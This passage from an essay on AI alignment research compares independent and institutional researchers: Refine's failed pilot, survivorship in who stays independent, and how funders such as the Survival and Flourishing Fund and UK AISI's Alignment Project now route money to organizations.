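These cases were chosen because they are well known, so counting them would prove little. But they rule out the strong claim that institutions always formalize more than individuals. Two people on grants produced infra-Bayesianism, while ARC, an organization, left its main concepts undefined. Shard theory wasn't one person's work either.

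Changes in one person's work are better evidence, because that person's talent and taste stay roughly constant. Turner had already proved theorems about power-seeking when he and Pope set out shard theory in words, so he didn't lack the mathematical skill. Wentworth, by contrast, published mainly sketches in 2021 and 2022, and the full proofs and error bounds came after he began working with Lorell. Lorell may well have helped, but by then Wentworth had also found better definitions and had much more experience with the problem. With only one such case, there is no way to tell how much Lorell's help mattered.

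### Five fellows in London

In 2022 Shimi tried to create more independent researchers with his incubator, Refine. The AI safety company Conjecture hosted it in London for three months and paid for the fellows' travel and housing, plus a stipend of about $3,000 a month. The fellows spent the first month discussing what the alignment problem is and how others had approached it. They then had about two months to come up with and test their own research ideas. They didn't have to work on Conjecture's projects or Shimi's.

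In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi says the aim was to find people who would develop radically different agendas, as Wentworth, Kosoy and Byrnes had. By that standard the result was zero out of five:

- Two fellows were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing approaches.
- One was still developing an idea.
- One had found a neglected way to help the field grow.
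- One felt unready to work on alignment directly.

The fellows published about 25 posts, and all said they would highly recommend the programme. Shimi nevertheless concluded that the pilot had failed at its original goal. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so he was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. Each fellow was also weak in at least one of the traits Shimi thought independent work required, such as generating ideas or coping with its emotional and financial strain. He thought he should have started with explicit exercises, a survey of existing research and a serious attempt to find flaws in people's models of alignment.

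Shimi came to doubt the goal as well, because training more people to find new directions leaves the hardest questions to them. He didn't plan another cohort. A later programme, *AFFINE*, has run a retreat where participants teach one another and look for new ways to frame the problem.

Refine is weak evidence about working alone. If one fellow in ten could found a radically new agenda, a group of five would still produce none 59% of the time. Three months is also very short, since Wentworth took more than two years after leaving his job to reach the Telephone Theorem. And the fellows had colleagues, an office and an income during that time, so their results don't show the effects of isolation.

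### Who becomes independent, and who stays

Refine's organizer, Shimi, admired researchers who can tolerate confusion for a long time without formalizing too early, and he wanted such people for the program. Even if Refine had succeeded, its early work would probably have been informal.

Selection can also happen without a programme. Wentworth argues that independent research suits alignment because much of the work is finding new frames and models, and another independent researcher agreed in a comment on *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. OpenAI similarly wants outsiders to explore conceptual ideas that don't fit any one organization's plans. If people who like vague questions tend to choose independence, independent work will look less formal on average even if working alone doesn't change how formally anyone works.

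Independent researchers who succeed then leave the group. Leake went from making games to receiving a grant and then running Orthogonal in what *Why I'm not yet a full-time technical alignment researcher* calls a "shockingly short timespan". Kosoy now leads a small laboratory called CORAL, and Shai and Riechers run Simplex. All three organizations grew out of unusually mathematical work, so counting only today's independent researchers misses some of the most exact frameworks. Researchers with informal frameworks also leave, as Turner did when he moved to Google DeepMind.

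Someone whose grant runs out after nine months usually doesn't leave a well-known framework behind. The frameworks compared here therefore come from people who kept finding support, and comparing them may lead us to underestimate the damage short grants do.

Members of MIRI's former agent foundations team faced this problem together. MIRI (2024) announced the split in a newsletter, and a commenter there who was helping them look for a new home said that AFFINE had applied for money for several of them but had received only small amounts. It still looked as though they would have to apply separately. The commenter thought they would probably do better with separate agendas than if someone pushed them to work more closely. On that view, they needed shared administration and stable funding more urgently than a common research plan.

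### Where the money goes now

Only three of the more than 100 recommendations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round are in a single researcher's name. One is for Eisenstat's programme, and another is $207,000 for James Payor's research on the foundations of formal verification (proving that software does what its designers intended). Among organizations, the fund recommended $1,019,000 for Dovetail and $647,000 for Simplex. Much of this money still supports mathematical theory, but most of it now reaches researchers through organizations.

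The largest new source of funding is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched in July 2025. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The project shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It has £27 million available in total, and OpenAI contributed $7.5 million. Grants are typically between £50,000 and £1 million, and some come with computing power and expert support. These terms address all three supposed disadvantages of working alone, but they benefit a different group from the researchers who work alone.

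OpenAI calls this research independent, meaning that it is done outside the leading AI companies. The three projects that UK AISI chose to describe come from LawZero (Yoshua Bengio's non-profit), economists at Yale and MIT, and physicists at Stanford, not from individuals living on small grants.

Assessors judged each application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. None of these published criteria requires theorems. The funded fields include mathematics and learning theory, as well as economics and cognitive science. One aim of the Stanford project is to test, at a meaningful scale, a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. This combines exact theory with experiments, while the LawZero project focuses mainly on building a system.

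The process probably favours questions that are already fairly exact. Shortlisted applicants had to refine their execution plan and budget, and then expert reviewers examined the full proposal. A mathematician who wants to improve a known bound can write such a plan quite easily, but Wentworth would have found it much harder in 2021, when he didn't yet know which definition of an abstraction was right.
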